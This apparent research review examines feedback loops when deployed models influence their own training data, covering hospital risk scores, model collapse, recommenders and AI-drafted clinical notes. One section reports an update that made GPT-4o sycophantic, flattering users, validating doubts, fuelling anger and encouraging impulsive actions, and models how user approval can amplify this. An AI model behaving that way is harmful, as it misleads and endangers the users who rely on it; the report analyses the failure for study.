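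In the simulations, only wrong predictions of death can change the labels. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, Adam and colleagues assume that the patient gets full treatment and dies anyway, so the label is correct. This is reasonable when the choice is between curative and palliative care, but less so if staff pay less attention to patients with low risk scores. The simulations also leave out averted outcomes, which the 2022 paper treats as a separate problem.

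A real hospital could have both problems at once, and they could cancel out in the records. Suppose that, among the 260 flagged patients, extra care saves 40 who would have died and premature palliative care kills 40 who would have lived. The records still show 80 deaths and 180 survivors among flagged patients, so the death rate, the false positive rate and the share of deaths that the model flagged are the same as they would have been without the model.

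Evidence of error amplification outside simulations is limited. Adam and colleagues cite one real-world example from the housing market, where an analysis found that price estimates on the property website Zillow amplified pricing errors, particularly overestimates.

### Accurate models that harm patients

An accurate model can also cause this kind of harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital treats everyone, but the therapy has side effects and the hospital wants to reduce overtreatment. It decides to treat only patients with a good chance of surviving six months. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse chance, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours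 respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

With invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the result might look like this:

| Who gets radiotherapy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Slow-growing tumours only | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

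Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC goes up because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. If another hospital that has never used radiotherapy starts giving it to patients with fast-growing tumours, twenty more patients survive and the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the helpful one.

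van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in AUC indicates harm. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature, that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Care then changes for only one of the two groups:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | Whose care changes | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
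| Everyone | Better prognosis only | Worse prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Better prognosis only | Better prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Worse prognosis only | Better prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Worse prognosis only | Worse prognosis | Harm | Benefit |

The AUC rises when the gap between the groups widens, either because the better group improves or the worse group deteriorates. If a treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival and the hospital reserves it for patients with a better prognosis, the AUC provably can't fall. An alarm for falling AUC would therefore never go off, however many patients lost a treatment they needed. In numerical experiments with ordinary treatment effects, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some of the harmful cases.

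Doctors do ration treatment in this way. Prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The danger is greater for groups that have received poor care. An accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them, and doctors may then withhold treatment that would have worked.

Calibration is more informative in the radiotherapy example, where the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But calibration also gets worse when a model helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it changes no patient's chance of the outcome, and they conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

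That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the hospital had instead used the model to stop treating slow-growing tumours, on which radiotherapy has no effect in the example. Survival would stay the same and the model would remain perfectly calibrated, but 100 patients would avoid the side effects, as the policy intended.

Official guidance offers little protection against these harms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that US and European regulators' monitoring recommendations focus on predictive performance. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, calls the self-fulfilling prophecy "a hazard largely absent from generic guidance".

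van Amsterdam and colleagues consider only one deployment, without retraining, but their example also shows what retraining would do. A model trained on the new records predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. The hospital continues to withhold radiotherapy from them, and 20% survive. The model is now at a stable point, with perfect calibration and an AUC of 0.71, and 20 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months when radiotherapy would have kept them alive longer.

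## How large is the problem in hospitals, and do models retrain there?

The best estimate from a working hospital is that prevented outcomes would reduce a model's AUC by less than 2% at each retraining. It combines a small set of observations with a simulation, because the hospital was still deciding whether to retrain. Few hospitals seem to retrain their models, so direct evidence is scarce.

### An early warning system in Toronto

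The estimate concerns CHARTwatch, an early warning system on the general medicine ward of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Every hour, a program collects each patient's age, sex, blood test results and vital signs, and a model classifies their risk of dying or needing intensive care as high, medium or low. If the risk is high, the program alerts the ward's doctors and the nurse in charge by phone, and staff should then check the patient's vital signs every four hours. The ward has about 84 patients at a time and gets an average of 2.6 alerts a day.

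The hospital first ran the model silently, without showing anyone its predictions:

| | Silent test, January–May 2020 | In use, August 2020–March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Alerted patients who died or went to intensive care | 17% | 26% |
| Share of all deaths and transfers that the high-risk group captured | 48% | 57% |

If the alerts had prevented most of the outcomes they predicted, the values in the last two rows should have fallen, but they rose. We can learn little about smaller effects from this, because the pandemic began during the silent test and changed both the patients and the ward.

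Colacci, Adam and colleagues, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, measured the effect more directly. They followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying clinicians as the alerts came in and reviewing the patients' charts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on alerts they agreed with.

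The researchers then simulated retraining with effective intervention rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, assuming that the model catches 70% of bad outcomes. They considered 0.1 closest to what they had seen on the ward. At that rate, each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. If each retraining lowered the AUC by 0.01, ten would lower it from 0.76 to 0.66. The group appears to have published these results only as a poster.

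So the alerts, the clinicians' reactions and the patients' outcomes are observations, while the retraining and the loss of AUC are simulated. The effective intervention rate is partly observed and partly judged, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without an alert. It also rests on very few patients. If 26 of 100 alerts preceded a recorded death or transfer, a rate of 0.1 means that the alerts prevented about three more. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, even if the researchers judged every case correctly.

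### Why the estimate is milder than earlier simulations

We would expect a loss of about this size at such a low rate. In the first section's example of 1,000 patients, if nurses prevented 6 instead of 30 of the 60 correctly predicted cases, the original model's AUC would fall only from 0.81 to 0.80. A model retrained on the new records would predict a risk of 36% for the alarm group instead of 40%, but its ranking of patients wouldn't change. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes a similar pattern in a simulation with a published hospital model, where the apparent AUC fell substantially only as interventions became both very frequent and very effective.

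Vaid and colleagues reported a much larger loss at a rate of only 0.05, but their simulation also included deaths from neglect, which probably caused most of the loss. The simulations of error amplification assumed that doctors withdraw treatment after false alarms and the patients then die, but CHARTwatch alerts mainly prompt more care. Clinicians also disagreed with about a third of those alerts.

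The choice of label also matters. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a 26% reduction in such deaths, which seems hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.1. If high-risk alerts capture 57% of recorded deaths and transfers, preventing a tenth of the correctly predicted ones would reduce the total by only about 6%. But CHARTwatch's label counts a transfer to intensive care as a bad outcome, so if an alert leads to a transfer that saves the patient's life, the label is still positive. The model can therefore save lives without many averted outcomes entering its training data.

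The 26% may also be too high. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the study compared periods before and after deployment, with 13,649 admissions to general medicine and 8,470 to other medical wards that had no alerts. The study was not randomised, so other changes in general medicine could explain part of the difference.

### Effects the estimate may miss

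The same label can create a self-reinforcing loop. If an alert leads to an unnecessary transfer to intensive care, the records will make the alert look correct. During training, the developers also counted transfers to palliative care as bad outcomes. CHARTwatch sends the palliative care team a daily list of patients newly classified as high risk, and the team asks the patients' doctors whether a consultation would help. Some of the resulting transfers might not have happened without the model. Colacci and colleagues simulated only prevented outcomes, so their estimate doesn't cover transfers that the alerts may cause.

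Alerts can also change the model's inputs. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* warns that using checks of vital signs as inputs may create feedback loops. The data for CHARTwatch included whether staff had taken each measurement in the past six hours and how long ago they last took it. Frequent checks in the old records may have meant that a nurse was worried, but now they may simply follow an alert. Staff made at least four checks within a day of the alert for about 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% later. The effect on CHARTwatch depends on how much weight the final model gives these inputs.

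False alarms can rise even when AUC falls only slightly, so Adam and colleagues recommend monitoring the false positive rate instead.

Colacci and colleagues also tested a remedy, removing patients from the training data if they had an alert but no bad outcome. They conclude that this may help. However, it also removes nearly all the evidence of false alarms. In the example of 1,000 patients with 6 cases prevented, the rule would drop 96 records to get rid of 6 misleading ones. The 54 patients left in the alarm group would all have deteriorated, so a new model would put the risk for similar patients at 100%. The model might still rank patients well, but its probabilities would be far too high. Pou-Prom and colleagues mention another option, training on a substitute label that still identifies high-risk patients when they avoid the bad outcome.

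### An admission score for most of Scotland

Developers in Scotland had to train a new model on records that an older one had influenced. SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for almost the entire population, and general practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores. Version 3 went into use in 2012–13, and its formula stayed the same for the next decade.

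*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4 of a tool for predicting emergency admissions, built from the records of 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. GPs could see version 3's scores during that time, so any admissions they prevented in response would make version 4 underestimate the risk. Version 3 had less of this problem because earlier scores covered under 30% of the population. The researchers couldn't measure how much GPs' responses had changed the data because the score was available across the country.

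They proposed giving GPs the higher of the two versions' scores. Suppose version 3 puts a patient's risk at 40%, and extra care reduces it to 30%. Version 4 learns the lower figure. If version 4 replaced version 3, the GP might withdraw the care and the risk would return to 40%. Under the proposal, the GP still sees 40%. If version 4 detects a risk that version 3 missed, the GP sees the higher figure from version 4.

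Liley and colleagues considered it impractical for GPs to act on version 3 first and then use version 4 to see what risk remained. Showing the higher of the two scores slightly worsened both AUC and calibration on their data, but they preferred that to underestimating someone's risk.

The proposal protects patients from one kind of mistake, but it would be hard to repeat indefinitely. If better treatment reduces a risk, version 3 will keep giving the old figure. A fifth version would learn from data influenced by both earlier scores, and taking the highest of three would raise the scores further. GPs have limited time, so overestimating one patient's risk can take time away from another.

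On the available records, version 4 had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for version 3. Its list of the 50,000 people at highest risk included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than version 3's list did. This comparison may overstate version 4's advantage, because when a GP prevented an admission that version 3 had predicted, the record counted as an error for version 3, and version 4 could learn from similar records.

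The researchers also tested whether the new model would need regular retraining. A version trained as of May 2014 predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015, as long as they updated each person's data. Public Health Scotland therefore planned to recalculate scores monthly without changing the model. But GPs were using version 3 throughout the test. The results show that a model can stay accurate for years while the feedback stays the same, but they can't show what happens once GPs respond to version 4.

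### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts could produce a stronger loop, because early antibiotics may change the outcome within hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews two studies of these alerts. In the first, a before-and-after study that adjusted for changes in patients and long-term trends, deaths fell by 17%. In the second, deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose care teams confirmed the alert within three hours than among those whose teams took longer. Teams may respond faster to patients who are obviously ill, or on better-staffed shifts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the alert.

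A weak model has fewer chances to change its own labels by preventing the outcomes it predicts. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, had an AUC of only 0.63 in an outside evaluation. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that it missed two thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Its alerts could have prevented at most a third of the cases, though so many false alarms might still change how staff test and treat patients.

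Ordinary drift can also disrupt sepsis alerts. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily switched off its alerts because the change in patients had altered the pattern of warnings, according to I.M. Matters (2023). None of these reports describes a sepsis model that got worse after retraining on outcomes it had influenced.

### How often hospitals update their models

*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 publications about 56 models in clinical use. Developers had updated only seven, or 13%. They recalibrated four, which means adjusting the predicted probabilities to fit new data, and removed input features from two. The publication about the seventh didn't explain the method. Three of the four recalibrated models came from one publication.

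The true share could be higher, because a paper about introducing a model may be published before the model is first updated. The review also covered only published models that predict a future yes-or-no outcome. Still, it contains no evidence that hospitals routinely retrain such models from scratch.

Recalibration doesn't avoid the problem of averted outcomes. But simple recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it can't move the most treatable group below the others.

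*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) distinguishes three approaches to updating models. In conventional updating, developers fix particular problems as they notice them. Dynamic updating adds continuous monitoring, but each update is still a separate operation. In continuous updating, new data regularly flow back into the model. Hatherley also urges caution for a reason unrelated to labels, which is that doctors learn from experience when to trust a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. The doctor and the model together may then temporarily do worse, even if the model has improved.

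More monitoring could lead to more retraining, sometimes for the wrong reason. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that a helpful alert's success can look like drift. Balcarcel and colleagues note that there is little guidance on updating models safely. They add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how treatment prompted by predictions might affect later performance.

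### Rules for models that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer needs to change a medical device already on the market. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a 2022 law created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in the plan the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one.

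The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), writing for a law firm, explain that the manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as planned and that some modifications still need a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance isn't legally binding.

A requirement to assess a retrained model doesn't specify which outcomes the manufacturer should use. If a plan required good calibration on recent records, a model that had learned from averted outcomes would pass and the original would fail. A plan could specify a better test, but the manufacturer and the FDA would have to recognise the problem first.

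So far, most manufacturers don't use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter that calls this a missed opportunity to improve devices.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops. The Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. As of late 2026, these duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies them from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028.

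Article 15 sets no numerical limit and prescribes no method. It's unclear whether a model that developers retrain once every few years "continues to learn". The reference to biased outputs fits error amplification better than it fits averted outcomes, where the original prediction was correct.

The US and EU rules do not govern CHARTwatch's use in Canada or SPARRA's in Scotland. The Canadian, US and British regulators have jointly published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. The last is that developers should monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining. Pou-Prom and colleagues report that CHARTwatch met all ten. For the last, they describe regular monitoring by a hospital committee but leave safe retraining to further research.

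## What happens when a generative model's output becomes training data?

The hospital models in the last few sections influenced their training data by changing what doctors did. A generative model can write the data itself, which the first section called authorship. The harm depends mainly on how much human-made data the next model also gets and how the generative model chooses among its possible outputs.

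### Tags that train the next tagger

Taori and Hashimoto describe a photo site where some users tag their pictures by hand and others let a model do it. The developer collects all the tagged photos and trains a new model on them. Each round adds m photos tagged by people and k tagged by the latest model. The photos always come from the same source, so only the tags can drift.

In one example, the photos show female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, but it is impossible to tell from a photo which the woman is. A model that always gives its top answer tags every photo "nurse", while a model that samples from its probabilities tags a random two thirds "nurse" and the rest "doctor".

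Suppose the collection starts with 3,000 human-tagged photos, and each round adds 200 with human tags and 800 with model tags. The share of "nurse" tags in the collection then changes like this:

| Rounds | Model gives its top answer | Model samples (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Long run | 93.3% | 66.7% |

A model that samples its answers gets only 56% of these photos right, compared with 67% for a model that gives its top answer, but it does less damage to the data.

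Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the model's outputs have nearly the same bias as its training data, whatever labels those data contain. If the two never differ by more than δ, and δ doesn't grow as data accumulate, the bias of the model's outputs stays within

(m + k)/m × δ

of the bias in the human data, however many rounds follow. Suppose a sampling model always uses "nurse" 2 percentage points more often than its training data do. Since 80% of new tags come from the model, the error builds up to 2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 10 points, exactly the bound. If half the new tags were human, it would build up to only 4 points. For the top-answer model, δ is at least 33 points, so the bound is over 100 points and guarantees nothing.

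Their experiments mostly follow this pattern. In one, a model labelled the people in photos of activities such as cooking. Women made up 70% of the people in the data, but the first model labelled 90% as women, and after 16 rounds of retraining on 80% model-generated labels, the figure was 97%. In another, GPT-2, a small language model, completed sentences for 13 rounds. The average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most likely text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling.

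Using a model's top answers doesn't always cause problems, though. On a set of photos, half of which showed dogs, a classifier that always gave its top answer increased its share of "dog" predictions by only 0.8 points over 90 rounds, while its accuracy improved. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the tendency of classifiers that fit their training data almost perfectly to reproduce the proportions in those data. They applied the same idea to stabilise beam search, training GPT-2 for five times as long. The final model produced 0.8 quotation marks per completion instead of 5.7, but the extra training also made the first model copy more. A quarter of its five-word sequences came directly from the training data, up from 11%.

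### Model collapse

When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare content disappears over many generations, because sampling preserves proportions only on average. Suppose a model mentions a rare disease in 1% of its texts, and it writes 100 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case neither the successor nor any later model will mention it.

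Shumailov and colleagues described this kind of degradation, known as model collapse, in a 2024 *Nature* paper. In the experiments they first reported in 2023, they trained each model on a fixed number of samples from the previous one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers usually keep their old data. They compared two methods, replacing the data in each round and adding to it.

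For linear regression, the difference can be calculated exactly. Let E be the error of the first model, which trains on real data. If each later model trains only on the latest synthetic batch, every round adds fresh noise, and the nth model has an error of nE. If the data accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore adds only E/i² to the squared error, and the total is

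E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.65E. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered synthetic data that grow just as fast but don't include the original data:

| Training data | Error of 10th model | Error of 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 10E | 100E |
| Growing amounts of synthetic data only | about 2.9E | about 5.2E |
| Original data and all synthetic batches | 1.55E | 1.63E |

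Keeping the original data prevents collapse in this setting, but the synthetic data still increase the error. The 100th model's error is 63% higher than that of the first, which was trained only on the original data. With 100 batches of real data, the error would have fallen below E/100. A developer who could recognise the synthetic batches would do better to leave them out.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in small language models trained on children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous generation's, the error rose, and it rose faster if the models chose their most likely words more often. When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this experiment didn't test human text. In a test with pictures of faces, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and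 details such as glasses disappeared.

### How much real data is enough?

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. It compares a model trained on a mixture with one trained on the same total amount of real data. By that standard, the regression model above has also collapsed, although its error is bounded. By contrast, *Position* (2025), a paper about the many meanings of "model collapse", argues that a lasting share of real data is sufficient to avoid collapse but not necessary. When synthetic batches accumulate, the error can stay bounded even as the real share tends to zero.

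*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data prevents collapse if the models are sufficiently well behaved, but that some models still collapse severely when data accumulates.

Hardt analyses retraining when new real data keep arriving. If a share λ of each round's training data comes from the latest model and the rest is real, each round multiplies the gap between the model's word probabilities and the real ones by λ. With 20% real data (λ = 0.8), the gap shrinks tenfold in 11 rounds.

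The real share can even fall over time, if it falls slowly enough. If it is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, the gap still shrinks to zero. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half the original gap remains forever. In general, the gap closes only if the real shares add up to infinity.

Keeping old synthetic data makes this correction much slower. Suppose 20% of the data added each round is real, and the initial dataset, which contains the error, is the same size as each round's additions. Shrinking the gap tenfold then takes over 100,000 rounds if the developer keeps everything, compared with 11 if the developer discards the old data each round.

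This is compatible with the advice to accumulate data because the two results address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with good data and ask whether later noise ruins the model, so old data help by diluting the noise. Hardt starts with a flawed model and asks how quickly real data correct it, so old synthetic data hinder the correction because they contain the flaw. The advice that fits both results is to keep old real data and discard old synthetic data, if the developer can tell them apart.

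Hardt again assumes unlimited data, so in his analysis rare content never disappears by chance, and a model trained only on its own output doesn't change. The collapse in the earlier experiments must therefore come from factors this analysis leaves out, such as limited samples and models that can't fit their data exactly.

### When users' approval trains the model

People's ratings can also decide which of a model's outputs influence the next version. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

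OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes.

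Users' preference for agreeable answers could compound over many rounds of retraining. Suppose a model gives agreeable and frank answers equally often, and users approve of 60% of the agreeable ones and 50% of the frank ones. If each new model reproduces the mix of answers approved in the previous round, the odds of an agreeable answer rise by a factor of 1.2 per round. After ten rounds, 86% of answers are agreeable. Human involvement doesn't stabilise this loop, because the users' preference drives it.

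OpenAI's case involved a single update, so it is evidence of the bias in approval but not that the bias grows over repeated rounds. It also shows why such a bias is hard to notice. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, and it did well on measures that included the same kind of thumbs-up ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

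### Recommenders that read their own recommendations

Some recommenders now use language models to write user profiles, generate additional training data or name the recommended items directly. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulated one system of each type on records of film ratings, book purchases and restaurant reviews, and retrained the systems over five periods. In the main setting, which the researchers describe as a stress test, users consumed everything the system recommended and nothing else.

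The generated data contained many errors from the start. When GPT-4o guessed users' occupations from their film ratings, it was wrong for 93% of users. It often chose "film critic", which isn't among the occupations in the data. The system that directly named items invented 4% to 13% of them, depending on the data set.

Most of these errors persisted without growing much. The error rate for occupations stayed above 93%, and the share of film users whom GPT-4o labelled as men went from 85.9% to 86.8%. But the bias towards popular items increased over the five periods. On the film data, the system that named items directly also found up to 6% fewer of the films that users had actually chosen. When real choices made up half of the new data, it found 24% more in the last period than in the first.

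Park and colleagues also suggest that this system came to rely on its own earlier recommendations, but their results don't establish that it had any special preference for them. For 86% to 92% of users, the item in their history that most influenced the model, as measured by its attention scores, was one that the system had added. When half of the new items were users' real choices, this fell to between 45% and 65%. If the model simply paid most attention to recent items, we would expect figures near 100% and 50%, because those are the shares of recent items that the system added.

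They also divided users into two groups by their final positions in the model's internal map of users, and found that the groups had moved apart. Grouping users by where they end up makes some separation likely even if they move at random. But a conventional recommender showed little or no separation under the same procedure, so the grouping method probably doesn't explain all of it.

### AI-drafted clinical notes

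In 2024, 31.5% of non-federal US acute-care hospitals used generative AI in clinical work, according to figures cited in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). When a doctor signs a note drafted by a model, the text becomes part of the patient's record, and developers may later train on it.

Small omissions could then add up. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, and each model mentions it 10% less often than the notes it learned from, even after doctors' corrections. If AI drafts every note and each model trains only on the latest notes, the finding appears in just 3.5% of notes after ten generations. If doctors write half of the notes themselves and always record the finding, the figure settles at 9.1%.

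In *Clinical Model Autophagy*, Shih (2026) argues that such a loop could gradually remove rare diseases from medical records. In his thought experiment, a model reports the correct measurement for a suspicious spot on a cancer scan but describes it as normal activity. The sentence reads well, so a busy doctor might miss the mistake. Shih acknowledges that nobody has observed this chain of events at scale. His claim that training on synthetic data inevitably leads to collapse overlooks the results on accumulated data.

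He and colleagues measured the effect in a laboratory by repeatedly training models on the previous generation's output alone, with no real reports or corrections by doctors. In one experiment, a model wrote reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays. Even with real images as input, the share of distinct reports fell from 96% to 0.9% after four generations, and 95% of the reports called the X-ray normal.

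Some of the figures for individual diseases are doubtful. He and colleagues also report that the last model found a collapsed lung in 95% of the X-rays, which can't be right if it called 95% of them normal. They may have counted reports that mention a collapsed lung only to rule it out.

Adding real radiology reports to the training data greatly limited the decline in GPT-2's ability to predict real reports. The researchers measured this ability using perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. Perplexity rose from about 5.4 to 211 after four generations without real data, but only to 8.2 with 25% real reports and 6.2 with 75%. However, the model's own reports remained repetitive. With 25% real data, they used only 43 different words, compared with 62 with no real data. Selecting the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones, and favouring unusual real reports, raised the count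 to 93.

Doctors' edits would be another source of human data in a working hospital. In the study, two physicians corrected 100 generated discharge summaries. They changed 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries and about 88% of the text from the last two generations. He and colleagues conclude that doctors can't be relied on to filter out bad text, because hurried reviewers miss it when the writing is fluent. That may be true, but these physicians did find and rewrite the bad text, and the study didn't test physicians working in a hurry.

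None of this measures what AI-drafted notes have done to models trained on live hospital records. Older, human-written records aren't a perfect standard either. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (Stummer, 2026) gives the example of a German doctor who sees a patient with borderline blood pressure and enters the code for hypertension, because it is the closest one available and justifies the visit for billing. A model trained on such codes would learn to overdiagnose hypertension, and if it then suggested codes to doctors, it could add more such errors to the record. Stummer's account of this loop is theoretical too.

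## How can a model be monitored and retrained without learning its own effects?

Most deployment logs pair the facts about a case with its outcome. In a hospital, these records can look the same for a patient who was never in danger and one saved by a timely warning. To tell them apart, the operator also needs to log the score, whether anyone saw it, what they did next, and which model version was running. Hospital systems can routinely capture much of this. Poursoltan and colleagues list risk estimates, alert delivery and acknowledgement, the clinician's response, response time, and treatment.

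A model's version matters because doctors may respond differently to a new model, even when it gives the same score as the old one. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) notes that SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for planning medical trials of AI, already recommends that researchers specify the version and how they will update it. Operators of generative models also need to mark model-written text, or they can't remove it from the training data later.

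Even a complete log doesn't show what a doctor would have done without the score. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, give this as one reason why treatment records alone rarely solve the problem. They add that most UK health services lack the systems to record every treatment. Some remedies from earlier sections, such as dropping flagged patients or regularisation, need less information, but they don't reliably recover the risk patients would have faced without the model. The methods in this section try to estimate what would have happened if the model had given a different output or none.

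### Testing for a loop

An operator may first want to know whether predictions affect outcomes. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. If people randomly labeled "high risk" fare differently from those randomly labeled "low risk", the label must have caused the difference.

Let α₀ and α₁ be the outcome rates in the two groups. For a standard chi-squared test at the 5% level, they estimate that each group needs at least

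N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases. If a warning lowers a risk from 40% to 20%, N is about 40. If it lowers a risk from 30% to 27%, N is about 1,740. These numbers are too optimistic, because with N cases per group the expected result lies right on the border of significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each group needs roughly twice as many.

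The smaller effect is about what we would expect from the Toronto early warning system, whose effective intervention rate researchers put at around 0.1. To detect it, the ward would need about 3,550 patients per group, which would take more than seven years at 2.6 alerts a day, even if the hospital randomised every alert. An effect this small would do little damage in any one round of retraining, but several rounds could pass before the hospital detected it.

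The test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If a label helped half the patients and harmed the other half equally, the two averages would match and the test would detect no effect. Few hospitals would tell doctors that randomly chosen patients are dying, so the method suits settings where a wrong prediction does little harm.

### Weighting what people see

Recommenders can randomise much more freely. Suppose that on each of 1,000 visits, a video service shows clip A with a probability of 0.9 and clip B with a probability of 0.1. It ends up showing A 900 times for 90 clicks and B 100 times for 20 clicks. A model that learned from raw counts would favour A. Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability with which the service showed the clip, known as its propensity:

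- A: 90 / 0.9 = 100 weighted clicks
- B: 20 / 0.1 = 200 weighted clicks

We would expect these clicks if the service had shown each clip on all 1,000 visits, so B is actually twice as popular.

In this case, dividing clicks by showings would have led to the same conclusion. Weighting becomes necessary when the service shows different clips to different people. Suppose it shows A to 90% of keen viewers but only 10% of casual ones:

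| Viewers | A shown | Clicks on A | B shown | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 keen | 900 | 270 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| 1,000 casual | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 135 (15%) |
| All | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 1,000 | 175 (17.5%) |

Both groups prefer B, but A has the higher overall click rate because the service showed it mainly to people who click a lot. Dividing each group's clicks on an item by the probability that the service showed it to that group gives 270/0.9 + 10/0.1 = 400 clicks for A and 40/0.1 + 135/0.9 = 550 for B, which correctly ranks B first.

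For recommenders that retrain repeatedly, *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) weights each rating using the probability of the recommendation, given what the model had learned by the previous step. The recommender has that information, so its operator can calculate and log the probability. Bandit methods that choose at random, such as Thompson sampling, work well with this weighting.

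Weighting requires every option to have some chance of being chosen, a condition called positivity. A greedy recommender violates this condition. If the service never shows clip B, no weight can recover the clicks it would have received. Recommenders that never show a user the same item twice also violate positivity. For those, Krauth and colleagues substitute the user's reaction to the same item at another time. In their simulations, this improved recommendations more than earlier corrections did. But the substitution assumes the reaction would have been the same at both times, which is false if the recommendations have changed the user's taste in between. They suggest modelling tastes that vary over time, but weighting alone corrects only for selection.

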